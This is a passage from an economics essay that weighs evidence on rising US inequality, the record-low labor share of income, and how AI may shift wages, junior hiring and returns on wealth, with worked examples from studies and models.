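Economists disagree about how unequal American incomes have become. Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and government benefits rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, who work on tax statistics for the US government, estimate that it rose only from 8% to 9%. Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe point out in *Measuring Income Inequality* that both teams start from tax returns and try to divide up all national income.

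Some of the disagreement goes back to earlier work that used tax returns more directly. That work put the top 1%'s share of pre-tax income at 21.5% for 2014, while *Top 1 Percent Income Shares* (Auten and Splinter, 2019) puts it at 13.1%. One reason for the difference is that falling marriage rates make inequality appear to rise in tax returns. If a low-income couple divorces, they file two returns instead of one. With more returns in total, the top 1% of returns includes more high earners, so its share of income rises even though nobody's pay has changed. Tax returns also omit most employer health insurance and government benefits, which matter most to people with lower incomes. After the tax reform of 1986, many business owners also began to report profits on their personal returns that they had previously kept inside corporations.

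The newer estimates of Piketty and colleagues deal with many of these problems. The largest remaining disagreement is about income that people hide from tax authorities. Piketty and colleagues assign most of it in proportion to the business and investment income people report, so a lot of it goes to the rich. Auten and Splinter rely more on random audits and assign less to the rich. Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020) quotes Splinter saying that special audit studies support this. But the audits miss two thirds of the income that officials think people hide. *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States"* (Iselin and Reck, 2024) argues that Auten and Splinter's results depend on assuming that auditors find hidden income about as well among the rich as among everyone else. That seems unlikely, since the rich can pay for more complicated ways to hide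 it.

The two teams also disagree about income that is legally exempt from tax. Partnerships can often deduct the cost of new equipment much faster than it wears out, so their owners receive income that never appears as taxable profit. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) say that Auten and Splinter assigned this income to people who run small businesses alone, who are much less rich than partners. Correcting this would raise both the level and the growth of the top 1%'s share. Auten and Splinter had already said, in a reply quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), that other reasonable assumptions would change their results little.

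The true increase is probably somewhere between the two estimates, and its exact size matters less for the forecast than the headlines suggest. Both teams find that inequality before taxes and benefits has risen since the 1970s, as Equitable Growth's *New research doesn't overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality* explains. Auten and Splinter (2024) find in *Income Inequality in the United States* that larger government transfers and more progressive taxes offset most of that rise. If they are right, the American economy produced wider gaps and the government responded by redistributing more. That would be reassuring about how governments respond, but not about what happens if they do nothing new. Auten and Splinter also accept that the share of wealth held by the richest has increased.

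### From partial to full automation

The economist David Ricardo told the British Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce demand for labor. By 1821 he had changed his mind, probably because of what was happening to weavers. In a letter that year, which Acemoglu and Johnson quote, he wrote that if machines could do everything workers did, there would be "no demand for labor". No country has come close to that extreme since.

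Every recovery in this history depended on work that machines couldn't do. In Allen's model, British wages caught up because new factories and railways needed workers. American schools narrowed pay gaps by preparing people for jobs that required education. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators found work as typists and waitresses. Full automation would leave no such work except where buyers want a person to do it, so past wage recoveries are weak evidence that wages would recover again.

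The rise in inequality since 1980 is also weak evidence of what full automation would do, because it came largely from differences in pay. Full automation would make those differences matter much less and ownership matter much more, so extending the trends of the past 40 years would predict the wrong kind of inequality.

History is more useful for the years before full automation, when machines can do many jobs but not all. Workers who lose their occupation partway through a career often don't recover, even if the economy creates plenty of jobs for their children. The number of workers this happens to depends on how fast the machines arrive, whether employers are short of workers, and what governments do about schools and wages. Britain did recover, but on Allen's dates that took about 60 years, longer than most people's working lives.

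## Whether capital is replacing labor in the national accounts

In the third quarter of 2026, American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income in wages and benefits, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. Their share can fall without their pay falling. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and corporate profits grew much faster than pay.

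The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also puts the labor share in businesses outside farming at a record low, 53.0%, in a series that began in 1947. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) summarizes a November speech in which Barr said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001.

### What the figures count

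The 49.6% figure is the pay of employees divided by all income, including everything the self-employed earn. None of a self-employed carpenter's income counts as pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics instead assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector, and adds that amount to workers' pay. Its figure leaves out farms, government, nonprofits and owner-occupied homes, and covers about 76% of the economy.

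Gross domestic income also includes money that only covers depreciation. Suppose a country's gross domestic income is $100. Employees receive $50 and the self-employed $7, $16 covers depreciation, $6 goes to taxes on sales and property, and the remaining $21 is profit, interest and rent.

| Way of counting | Labor share |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay as a share of all income | 50% |
| Also counting $5 of self-employed income as pay | 55% |
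| Also leaving out depreciation | 65% |
| Also leaving out taxes on sales and property | 71% |

When employees receive half of gross income, owners of capital receive less than half as profit, because some of the remainder covers depreciation. Depreciation can also change the trend. If workers always received 65% of income after depreciation, but depreciation rose from 16% to 20% of gross income, their share of gross income would fall from 54.6% to 52%. This could well be happening now, because firms are spending heavily on chips that lose their value quickly.

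Housing has a similar effect. The national accounts treat homeowners as landlords who pay rent to themselves, and count most of that rent as income from capital. When rents rise faster than other prices, employees' share of total income falls even if machines have replaced no workers. The economist Matthew Rognlie argues that housing accounts for the long-run rise in capital's share of income after depreciation. Housing can't explain the record low in the business figures, because they exclude owner-occupied homes.

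### When the share fell

Since 2017, businesses' labor cost per unit of output has risen by 24.4% and the price of that output by 32.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures imply that the labor share was about 56.5% in 2017 and has fallen by 3.5 points since. Much of the decline from the postwar range therefore happened before people began using chatbots at work.

The fall has sped up, with about 2 of those 3.5 points coming since the beginning of 2024. That fits the idea that AI is replacing workers, but inflation may explain part of it. The share dropped by about 0.6 points in the second quarter of 2026, when prices were rising at an annual rate of 7% and hourly pay at only 4%. Pay often takes a while to catch up after a burst of inflation, so workers may regain some of this. The share fell by another 0.4 points in the third quarter, when inflation was much lower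 and output per hour grew faster than pay. More falls of that kind would be better evidence of automation.

### Explanations for the decline

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) lists the leading explanations for the fall in labor's share of income as technology, globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. Machines that take over tasks could lower the labor share, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's work can't independently confirm that they did, because its main measure infers automation from falling labor shares.

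Machines could also become cheaper without taking over any new tasks. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman argued in 2014 that cheaper equipment had led firms around the world to use more capital and less labor. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution above 1. If capital owners start with a third of income and capital becomes 30% cheaper to use relative to wages, their share rises to 35% at an elasticity of 1.25, because firms use much more capital. At 0.7, firms use less extra capital, and the owners' share falls to 31%.

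Simcha Barkai's work points to market power as an explanation for labor's falling share. Barkai divides owners' income into the cost of capital (depreciation plus the return investors require) and pure profit (the rest). Take a firm that produces $100 of output with $60 of labor and $200 of capital. If capital costs 15% a year, the cost of capital is $30 and pure profit is $10. If interest rates fall and capital costs only 10%, the cost of capital falls to $20 and pure profit rises to $20. Barkai found that in American corporations since the 1980s, labor costs and the cost of capital had both fallen relative to output, while pure profit had risen. If machines were replacing workers, the cost of capital should have risen relative to output.

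Pure profit is hard to measure reliably because it is what remains after subtracting the costs of labor and capital, so any error in measuring capital ends up in it. Some of it may be an ordinary return on data, brands and other assets that the national accounts miss. Investors may also require a higher return than interest rates suggest, because business is risky. Owners receive the money either way, but stronger competition could reverse a fall in labor's share if market power caused it, and probably not if better machines did.

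The decline might also be partly due to changes in accounting rules. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas described a paper showing that the labor share has never fallen if the rules are held constant. The transcript gives the author's name as Atkinson, but Imas probably meant the macroeconomist Andrew Atkeson, who has written on the labor share.

These rules probably concern software and research. US statisticians once treated this spending as a running cost and now treat it as investment, which adds to measured output without adding to pay. Suppose that for every $100 of output under the old rules, workers receive $60 and spending on software and research grows from $2 to $10. Labor's share stays at 60% under the old rules but falls from 59% to 55% under the new ones.

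The new rules are reasonable, since software can earn income for its owner just as a lathe does. But they can't easily explain the latest fall, because accounting for all 3.5 points since 2017 would require investment in software and research to have grown by an amount equal to about 6% of business output in nine years, an enormous increase. The size of the long-run decline is less certain. Autor and Kausik quote figures in which the labor share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, but the series they use for their own estimates fell by only 0.1% a year from 1954 to 2019, or about 6% of its starting level. Some decline since 2001 is probably real, but national totals alone can't show how much of it comes from automation and how much from market power.

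### How easily firms have replaced labor with capital

Most of the evidence suggests that accumulating capital has not by itself lowered the labor share. Knoblach and coauthors reviewed 2,419 estimates of the elasticity of substitution from 77 studies, dating from 1961 to 2017. Trammell and Patel summarize the review as finding very robustly, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily replace labor. They also cite Oberfield and Raval, who studied firms and industries and found that extra capital quickly becomes less useful. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

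Autor and Kausik estimate the elasticity at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries together. The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value slightly above 1, and they note that published estimates range from 0.5 to 1.5. So the evidence suggests an elasticity below 1, but not always far below.

Piketty, by contrast, thinks capital has substituted easily for labor for hundreds of years. His evidence is that in Britain and France, both the ratio of capital to output and capital's share of income were lower in the middle of the 20th century than before or since. If capital and labor were complements, scarcer capital should have earned a larger share.

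Trammell and Patel offer several other explanations for that episode. Britain and France regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, which could have reduced what owners earned, and consumers may have shifted their spending toward goods that take less capital to produce. Rognlie also argues that capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions in both countries, once one excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation and the changing price of equipment. One episode in two countries, during a period that included wars and price controls, is weak evidence against so many other estimates.

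Automation could still have caused the recent decline in the labor share even if the elasticity is below 1, because the share can fall if machines take over new tasks fast enough, as in Korinek and Suh's model. The estimates are mainly evidence against cheaper equipment as the cause.

The thousands of past estimates of the elasticity are also a poor guide to technology that can do a worker's whole job. In the past, a trucking company that faced higher wages could buy larger trucks, but each truck still needed a driver. Once trucks can drive themselves, the same wage increase might lead the company to replace every driver. Past estimates can't show how strongly firms would respond to this option, because none of the firms studied had it. Even with existing technology, the elasticity may change as capital accumulates. Trammell and Patel suggest that a first doubling of capital might hardly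 reduce its usefulness, because many workers still lack good equipment, while later doublings might reduce it a lot.

Early figures for AI look different from the old pattern. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. At those minimum rates, spending per unit of output fell by almost 90% a year, yet total spending more than doubled. If people were quickly running out of uses for AI, such a large drop in cost should have reduced total spending. But many new technologies are adopted rapidly at first, and much of this spending is a bet on future demand.

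### Counting capital through the supply chain

A factory can look almost fully automated because other firms employ the people it depends on. Trammell therefore looks at how a good's price is split between capital and labor across its entire supply chain, including the making of the machines.

Suppose a computer sells for $1,000. The final factory pays $50 to its workers, leaves $150 for its owners and spends $800 on parts and materials. Capital receives 75% of the $200 earned at this step. If suppliers, and their suppliers in turn, pay $430 of the $800 to workers and $370 to owners, capital receives $520 in total, or 52% of the price. A complete count would also trace the income from making the factory's equipment, because some of the owners' $150 pays to replace machines that other people built.

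Trammell counts capital this way to get a figure of about 50% for American computers and electronics, and that figure has been very stable. Its stability in an industry with so many robots and so much expensive equipment suggests that even highly automated production has continued to need a lot of human work, and that outsourcing and specialized suppliers can make automation look more complete than it is.

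Trammell and Imas expect the capital share of some products to reach 100%. No product has reached it yet, so a clear rise toward it would be a new kind of evidence. However, this measure might not provide much warning, because if a few human tasks remain bottlenecks, their rising cost could keep the share near 50% until machines could do those tasks too. Market power can also raise the share without any automation, because profits count as capital income at every step of production.

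### Why wages can rise while the labor share falls

Real hourly pay in American business, including benefits, has risen by 10.8% since 2017, even though the labor share has fallen by 3.5 percentage points. Pay rose because output per hour grew by 21.9%, which more than offset the fall in the share. If the labor share had stayed at its 2017 level, the same growth in output would have raised real pay by about 18%. But output might have grown less without the changes that lowered the share.

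Automation can raise output per hour while lowering the labor share, and the average hourly wage is the product of the two. If output per hour rises from $100 to $110 and the labor share falls from 60% to 57%, the wage rises from $60 to $62.70. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, more automation raises wages while lowering the share.

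They estimate that the labor share is above that level in all twelve countries they study. For the United States, they find that a 1% fall in the labor share, such as from 60% to 59.4%, raises wages by 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of real wage growth from 1954 to 2019 to the falling share.

These estimates deserve much less confidence than the proof. When the elasticity of substitution is near 1, as they find for the United States, their formula for the percentage gain in wages from a 1% fall in the labor share is roughly

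λ × ln(k) − 1

where λ is the labor share and k is the amount of capital per hour worked. With a labor share of 0.6 and, say, $250 of capital per hour, wages gain 2.3%. If one measures the same capital in thousands of dollars, k becomes 0.25 and wages lose 1.8%. A real effect can't depend on the choice of units. Autor and Kausik also caution that their result assumes competition. If firms lower the labor share by using market power, wages should simply fall.

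Yango's model of AI and aging shows more clearly why wages and the labor share can move in opposite directions. It treats AI as a separate input alongside workers and ordinary capital. In a simplified version, suppose the amount of ordinary capital is fixed and its owners always receive a fraction a of income. If e is the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI, then more AI

- lowers the labor share if e is above 1
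- lowers wages only if e is above 1/a

When ordinary capital receives a third of income, the threshold for wages is an elasticity of substitution between AI and labor of 3. Between 1 and 3, more AI lowers the labor share but raises wages. In the following example, labor starts with 60% of income and AI with about 7%, and the amount of AI then grows tenfold.

| Elasticity between labor and AI | Labor share afterward | Change in wages |
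|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | +17% |
| 1 | 60% | +17% |
| 2 | 49% | +7% |
| 3 | 44% | 0% |
| 10 | 35% | −13% |

Standard estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are well below the wage threshold in Yango's full model, but the elasticity for an AI that could do everything a worker does would be near or above the highest in the table.

### Whether data centers crowd out better-paid work

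In the table, the amount of ordinary capital stays the same as AI grows. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that the AI boom is reducing investment in almost everything else, especially housing construction and manufacturing. Data centers employ very few people for their cost, so this shift lowers the demand for labor. Krugman expects slower wage growth and possibly falling real wages, but not mass unemployment.

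According to Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people once it is running. The US has about $700,000 of fixed assets per worker, so the same money spent elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Krugman cites Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend over $10 trillion on data centers through 2032, and calculates that this spending will support roughly ten million fewer jobs than it would have in other industries.

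The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that AI displaces other investment. Krugman's *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) shows that since the start of 2023, investment in information technology has risen as a share of the economy while all other investment has fallen. Krugman thinks the main cause is that borrowing for AI pushes up interest rates, which deter people from building houses and factories but matter less for chips that will soon be obsolete. Data centers also use scarce electricity and memory chips that other industries need.

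This can happen only when the economy is near full employment, since otherwise new spending puts idle workers and savings to use. The economy seems to be near that point, as unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But Krugman finds no such displacement during the technology boom of the 1990s, mostly because foreign investors supplied much of the money. The effect could weaken if more foreign money arrived. Other causes, such as government borrowing, could also have raised interest rates and reduced construction.

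The figure of ten million is less convincing. The average of $700,000 per worker appears to include housing, and a finished house employs even fewer people than a data center. If the AI boom mainly displaces housing, it will reduce construction jobs and make homes scarcer, but it won't take away much of the equipment people use at work.

Krugman doesn't expect ten million more people to be unemployed, so the effect on wages is more informative. About 166 million Americans have jobs. At $700,000 of capital each, that comes to about $116 trillion, and $10 trillion is about 9% of it. If data centers do nothing for workers and capital receives a third of income, having 9% less of all other capital than otherwise would lower wages by about 3% at an elasticity of 1 and about 6% at 0.5. That is roughly three to five years of recent growth in real pay.

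That is a serious loss, but AI that made workers more productive could make up for it. In the example above, the tenfold increase in AI raises wages by 7% to 17% if the elasticity between labor and AI is 2 or less. Krugman doubts that investors know whether the spending makes sense, and points to the $80 billion that Meta spent on its virtual world, the metaverse. If the data centers turned out to be a similar mistake, workers would have less of other kinds of capital and no productivity gain from AI to make up for it.

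## What AI has done to pay and hiring so far

National totals can show that labor's share of income is falling, but not which workers are losing. AI could widen pay gaps among workers by replacing beginners and enriching the people who build it. It could also narrow them by helping less skilled workers catch up or by taking over highly paid work, and the first experiments pointed toward narrower gaps.

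### Experiments with AI assistants

Early in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing assignments like the ones they did at work. Everyone did the first without help, and a randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second. AI cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%, according to Barr, and the people who had done worst on the first assignment improved the most.

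Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that was gradually introducing an AI assistant to suggest replies. The gradual rollout let them compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. Weaker and newer agents gained roughly 30%, while the best ones became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. The AI was trained on past conversations, so it probably passed on the best agents' methods to everyone else.

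If a novice solves two problems an hour and an expert solves three, a 30% gain for the novice alone cuts the expert's lead in output from 50% to 15%. The gap in pay may not shrink with it. The employer could raise the novice's pay, hold down the expert's, or hire fewer people.

AI advice doesn't always help weaker workers more. In a 2024 study, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. Running a business is more open-ended than answering customers' questions, and an owner has to judge which suggestions to follow.

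Better-educated workers also use AI more. Barr cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used it in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school degree or less. So AI could narrow gaps within an occupation while widening them between occupations.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that in a 2025 trial at Procter & Gamble, individual employees with AI did as well on product-development problems as teams without it. A company could use that gain to develop more products or to employ fewer people, and the trial can't show which it would choose.

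### When AI does the whole task

An AI agent carries out a task from start to finish instead of suggesting the next step. If an agent could solve 2.6 problems an hour on its own for less than a novice's wage, the company in the example would have no reason to hire the novice. The expert would still have work as long as some problems were too hard for the agent. So AI could first bring the novice's output close to the expert's and later replace the novice.

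*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

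Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, since their departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI, using Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI. Where people mainly ask for help with tasks, it was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did somewhat better than elsewhere. The researchers consider this their most direct evidence of how AI might be causing the decline.

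AI has barely affected base pay. New hires in jobs exposed to AI start on about the same pay as before relative to other new hires, though the records leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. A European Central Bank analysis, summarized in Note's *AI and the US labour market*, found that AI had widened gaps between American occupations in employment growth but not in pay.

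Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum compared firms instead of occupations, using résumés and job advertisements that cover 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. According to AI World, adopters' hiring of junior staff slowed sharply from early 2023, while their senior employment kept growing. But early adopters differ from other firms in many ways, and some might have cut junior hiring even without AI.

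### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Three changes could each have reduced the hiring of young programmers even without AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. A tax change in 2022 also made it harder for firms to deduct the cost of developing software.

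Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations. They also adjust for other differences between occupations. The table shows how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
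| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

The interest-rate adjustment isn't decisive, because it uses a measure from before 2020 that mostly reflects how rates affect goods-producing industries. A better reason to doubt that rates are the main cause is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall. Measured the same way, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and is 19% now.

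Adjusting for education halves the gap, and adjusting for everything at once leaves an 8-point gap that could be due to chance. If AI is best at what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic disrupted young graduates' schooling and employers now find them less prepared, the adjustment is right and the larger figure overstates AI's effect. Among occupations with few college graduates, young workers' employment also fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed, so problems specific to graduates can't explain everything.

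The hiring boom explains part of the decline, mostly the earlier part. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs had risen by 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, which only reversed the boom, had occurred by November 2022, and the other 17 or so came afterward.

A more serious doubt is whether ADP's clients resemble the rest of the country. The firms in the sample are larger than average and have more workers in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a 5.5-point gap to a 1.1-point advantage for exposed workers, which includes zero but not the ADP figure. The 19%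 gap is therefore probably too large for the country as a whole, if the two sources have continued to differ since 2024.

### France, Canada and Denmark

In France, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022, according to Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France. The difference amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. Bergeaud and colleagues also find that fewer contracts are ending, and that firms using AI intensively have about the same total employment as others. This resembles the American pattern of fewer hires without more departures.

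Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and says jobs people can do remotely are easier to automate. That overlap makes it hard to separate AI's effect on hiring from that of remote work, which may itself discourage firms from hiring beginners who need training.

In a survey in early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all the firms surveyed, had seen productivity gains. AI may have raised productivity more in computer programming, where output has been rising in both France and the United States while employment has fallen, according to INSEE (2026). Layoff announcements are less reliable evidence of AI's effects, because firms sometimes blame AI for cuts they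 are making for other reasons, as DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) warns.

Statistics Canada was more skeptical in a November 2026 study, which found that young Canadians were having more trouble getting jobs but that AI was not necessarily to blame, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported that month. Someone who examines only programmers and customer-service staff could easily mistake a general slump for an effect of AI.

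Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots, then linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. Users said they saved about 3% of their working time. But two years after ChatGPT's release, neither their earnings nor their hours had changed detectably, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than about 2%. Because the records cover actual pay, this is stronger evidence about wages than the ADP data, but it comes from before firms had capable agents.

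None of these studies shows that AI has narrowed pay gaps, as the first experiments suggested it might. Pay has stayed almost the same. The clearest change is that there are fewer openings for beginners in jobs exposed to AI, which makes incomes more unequal if those beginners end up unemployed or in worse jobs.

### How wage gaps could narrow while wealth gaps widen

In the longer run, AI could instead reduce wage inequality, because it can do much of the work of highly paid people. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund study, uses a British survey of 28,588 workers. More than 60% of workers in the top tenth by income are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with fewer than 20% in the bottom tenth. Lower-income workers were more exposed to the earlier automation of routine work. But workers in the top tenth also own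 the most wealth, and hold more of it in assets such as company shares.

Their model treats each income group as a separate part of the economy, in which

wage = (1 − a) × weight × output ÷ number of workers

Here *a* is the fraction of the group's tasks that machines do, and *weight* is the group's share of spending. Suppose AI raises the economy's output by 10.6%, as in the study's main scenario, and *a* starts at 0.40 for both highly paid and low-paid workers. If *a* rises to 0.50 for highly paid workers, their wages fall by about 8%, and if it rises only to 0.41 for low-paid workers, their wages rise by about 9%.

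Suppose one of the highly paid workers earns $200,000 and has $4 million in assets, while one of the low-paid workers earns $40,000 and has none. If AI also raises the return on assets from 5% to 7%, the gap in wages shrinks but the gap in total income grows.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Highly paid worker's wage | $200,000 | $184,000 |
| Highly paid worker's income from assets | $200,000 | $280,000 |
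| Low-paid worker's wage | $40,000 | $43,600 |
| Ratio of wages | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Ratio of total incomes | 10.0 | 10.6 |

The highly paid worker can also save the extra income, which widens the wealth gap further. A young surgeon with the same salary and no assets would just lose $16,000 a year.

Rockall and colleagues simulate this process for the whole British economy. They assume that AI raises the capital share by 5.5 percentage points from 2014 to 2048, as much as it rose from 1980 to 2014. Changes in the Gini coefficients below are in points on a 0–100 scale.

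| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 |
| AI only replaces work | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 |
| AI only replaces work, and firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 |

In the third scenario, highly paid workers are more likely to have jobs that AI complements, so they keep most of their lead in pay. In the fourth, firms adopt far more AI because replacing an expensive worker saves more money. Output rises by 20.7%, but average wages fall by 0.5%, so owners of capital receive essentially all of the gain.

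The wealth predictions in the first three rows are similar partly because they share two assumptions. One is that the supply of capital can't expand enough to keep returns from rising, and the other is that only a tenth of households can invest in the assets that benefit. If more households could invest, or if capital accumulated faster, wealth inequality would probably rise less. The first three scenarios also base the size of the shift toward capital on the past, so the study is more useful for comparing channels than for forecasting totals.

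The model also has no unemployment. Workers who lose tasks earn less but keep their jobs, and nobody changes occupation. So far, American firms have mostly left base pay alone and hired fewer beginners instead. A wage Gini that counts only people with jobs can fall even as the number of people without wages grows. ESRI's *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality* projects that income inequality in Ireland will rise however widely firms adopt AI, partly because of job losses.

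### A model in which pay gaps grow

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, reach a different result for wages because they group workers by their relationship to AI instead of their income. Their July 2026 model has three kinds of workers. Replaceable workers, such as routine coders and customer-service staff, do work that AI can also do. AI builders, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to produce AI but can also work elsewhere. The third group is everyone else, including doctors and teachers.

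While AI is replacing workers but has not yet replaced them all, employers can choose freely between AI and a replaceable worker, so the worker's wage has to match the price of AI. That price falls as AI becomes more productive. Builders' pay rises faster than the economy's output, because other industries must compete with AI companies for them. Doctors' and teachers' pay grows in line with output. With A for the productivity of AI and c for the fraction of AI's production cost that goes to builders, the equations imply that

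builders' pay ÷ replaceable workers' pay = constant × A^(1/c)

If c is 0.8, each doubling of AI's productivity multiplies this pay ratio by about 2.4. The number of workers of each kind doesn't affect the ratio, so training more engineers would not narrow the gap during the transition. A monopoly in AI would narrow the gap, since a higher price for AI protects the workers it can replace, but the economy would produce less.

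In the model, the gap also eventually stops growing. Once AI has displaced replaceable workers from all other industries, they all work for AI companies, checking and training the systems, and every group's pay rises with output. This is the least plausible part of the model, because AI companies may not need millions of former clerks, and builders could lose their advantage if AI learned to do AI research.

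Both studies could be right about wages. A coder's high salary could fall toward a nurse's, making pay more equal across most of the workforce, while a few thousand AI researchers pulled far ahead of everyone else. The Gini coefficient might then fall even as the top 0.1%'s share of wages rose. Jackson and Kanik's model is less informative about wealth, because in it labor alone produces AI and nobody earns income from capital unless AI is a monopoly.

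### What the data can detect so far

Even a large effect on beginners would hardly show up in employment statistics for the whole economy. People aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of the jobs in the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. The entire 19% shortfall is therefore at most about 1.2% of the sample's jobs, spread over more than three years in which total employment grew by 6%.

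Capable agents are also much newer than most of the data. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects that can take people days. As of March 2026, the best agent did only 4.17% of them at least as well as a professional. The ADP records end three months later, and the Danish results and the American census comparison end in 2024, so they all mainly measure the effects of chatbots and early agents.

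If better agents are starting to replace experienced workers, layoffs in exposed jobs should rise and pay in those jobs should fall behind pay elsewhere. By June 2026 the ADP data showed no rise in departures, but base pay had grown slightly more slowly for people of all ages who stayed in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Hyman and colleagues did find tentative signs of more layoffs in California among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

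## Who owns the capital and who earns the highest returns

In the British simulations, AI increases wealth inequality partly by raising the return on wealth. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) explains how this could happen. When machines take over tasks, firms need more capital. In textbook models, households eventually supply all the extra capital at the old return, so the gains from automation go to workers. Moll and colleagues assume instead that households will hold more capital only if the return rises. Automation then raises the return on wealth permanently, and fortunes grow faster while they last.

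### From automation to larger fortunes

In the simplest version of the model, all households earn the same return, and luck makes them unequal. Each year a household has a small chance of losing or spending everything it owns and starting again with only its wages. This could represent a failed business, an heir who spends the family fortune, or a parent who leaves nothing behind. Households that escape this keep getting richer. In the long run,

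r − ρ = p × σ × α

where

- r is the yearly return on wealth
- ρ is the discount rate, the return at which households would neither build up wealth nor run it down
- p is the chance of losing everything in a given year
- σ measures how large an extra return people need before they will spend less now in order to spend more later
- α is the net capital share, the fraction of income after depreciation that goes to owners of capital

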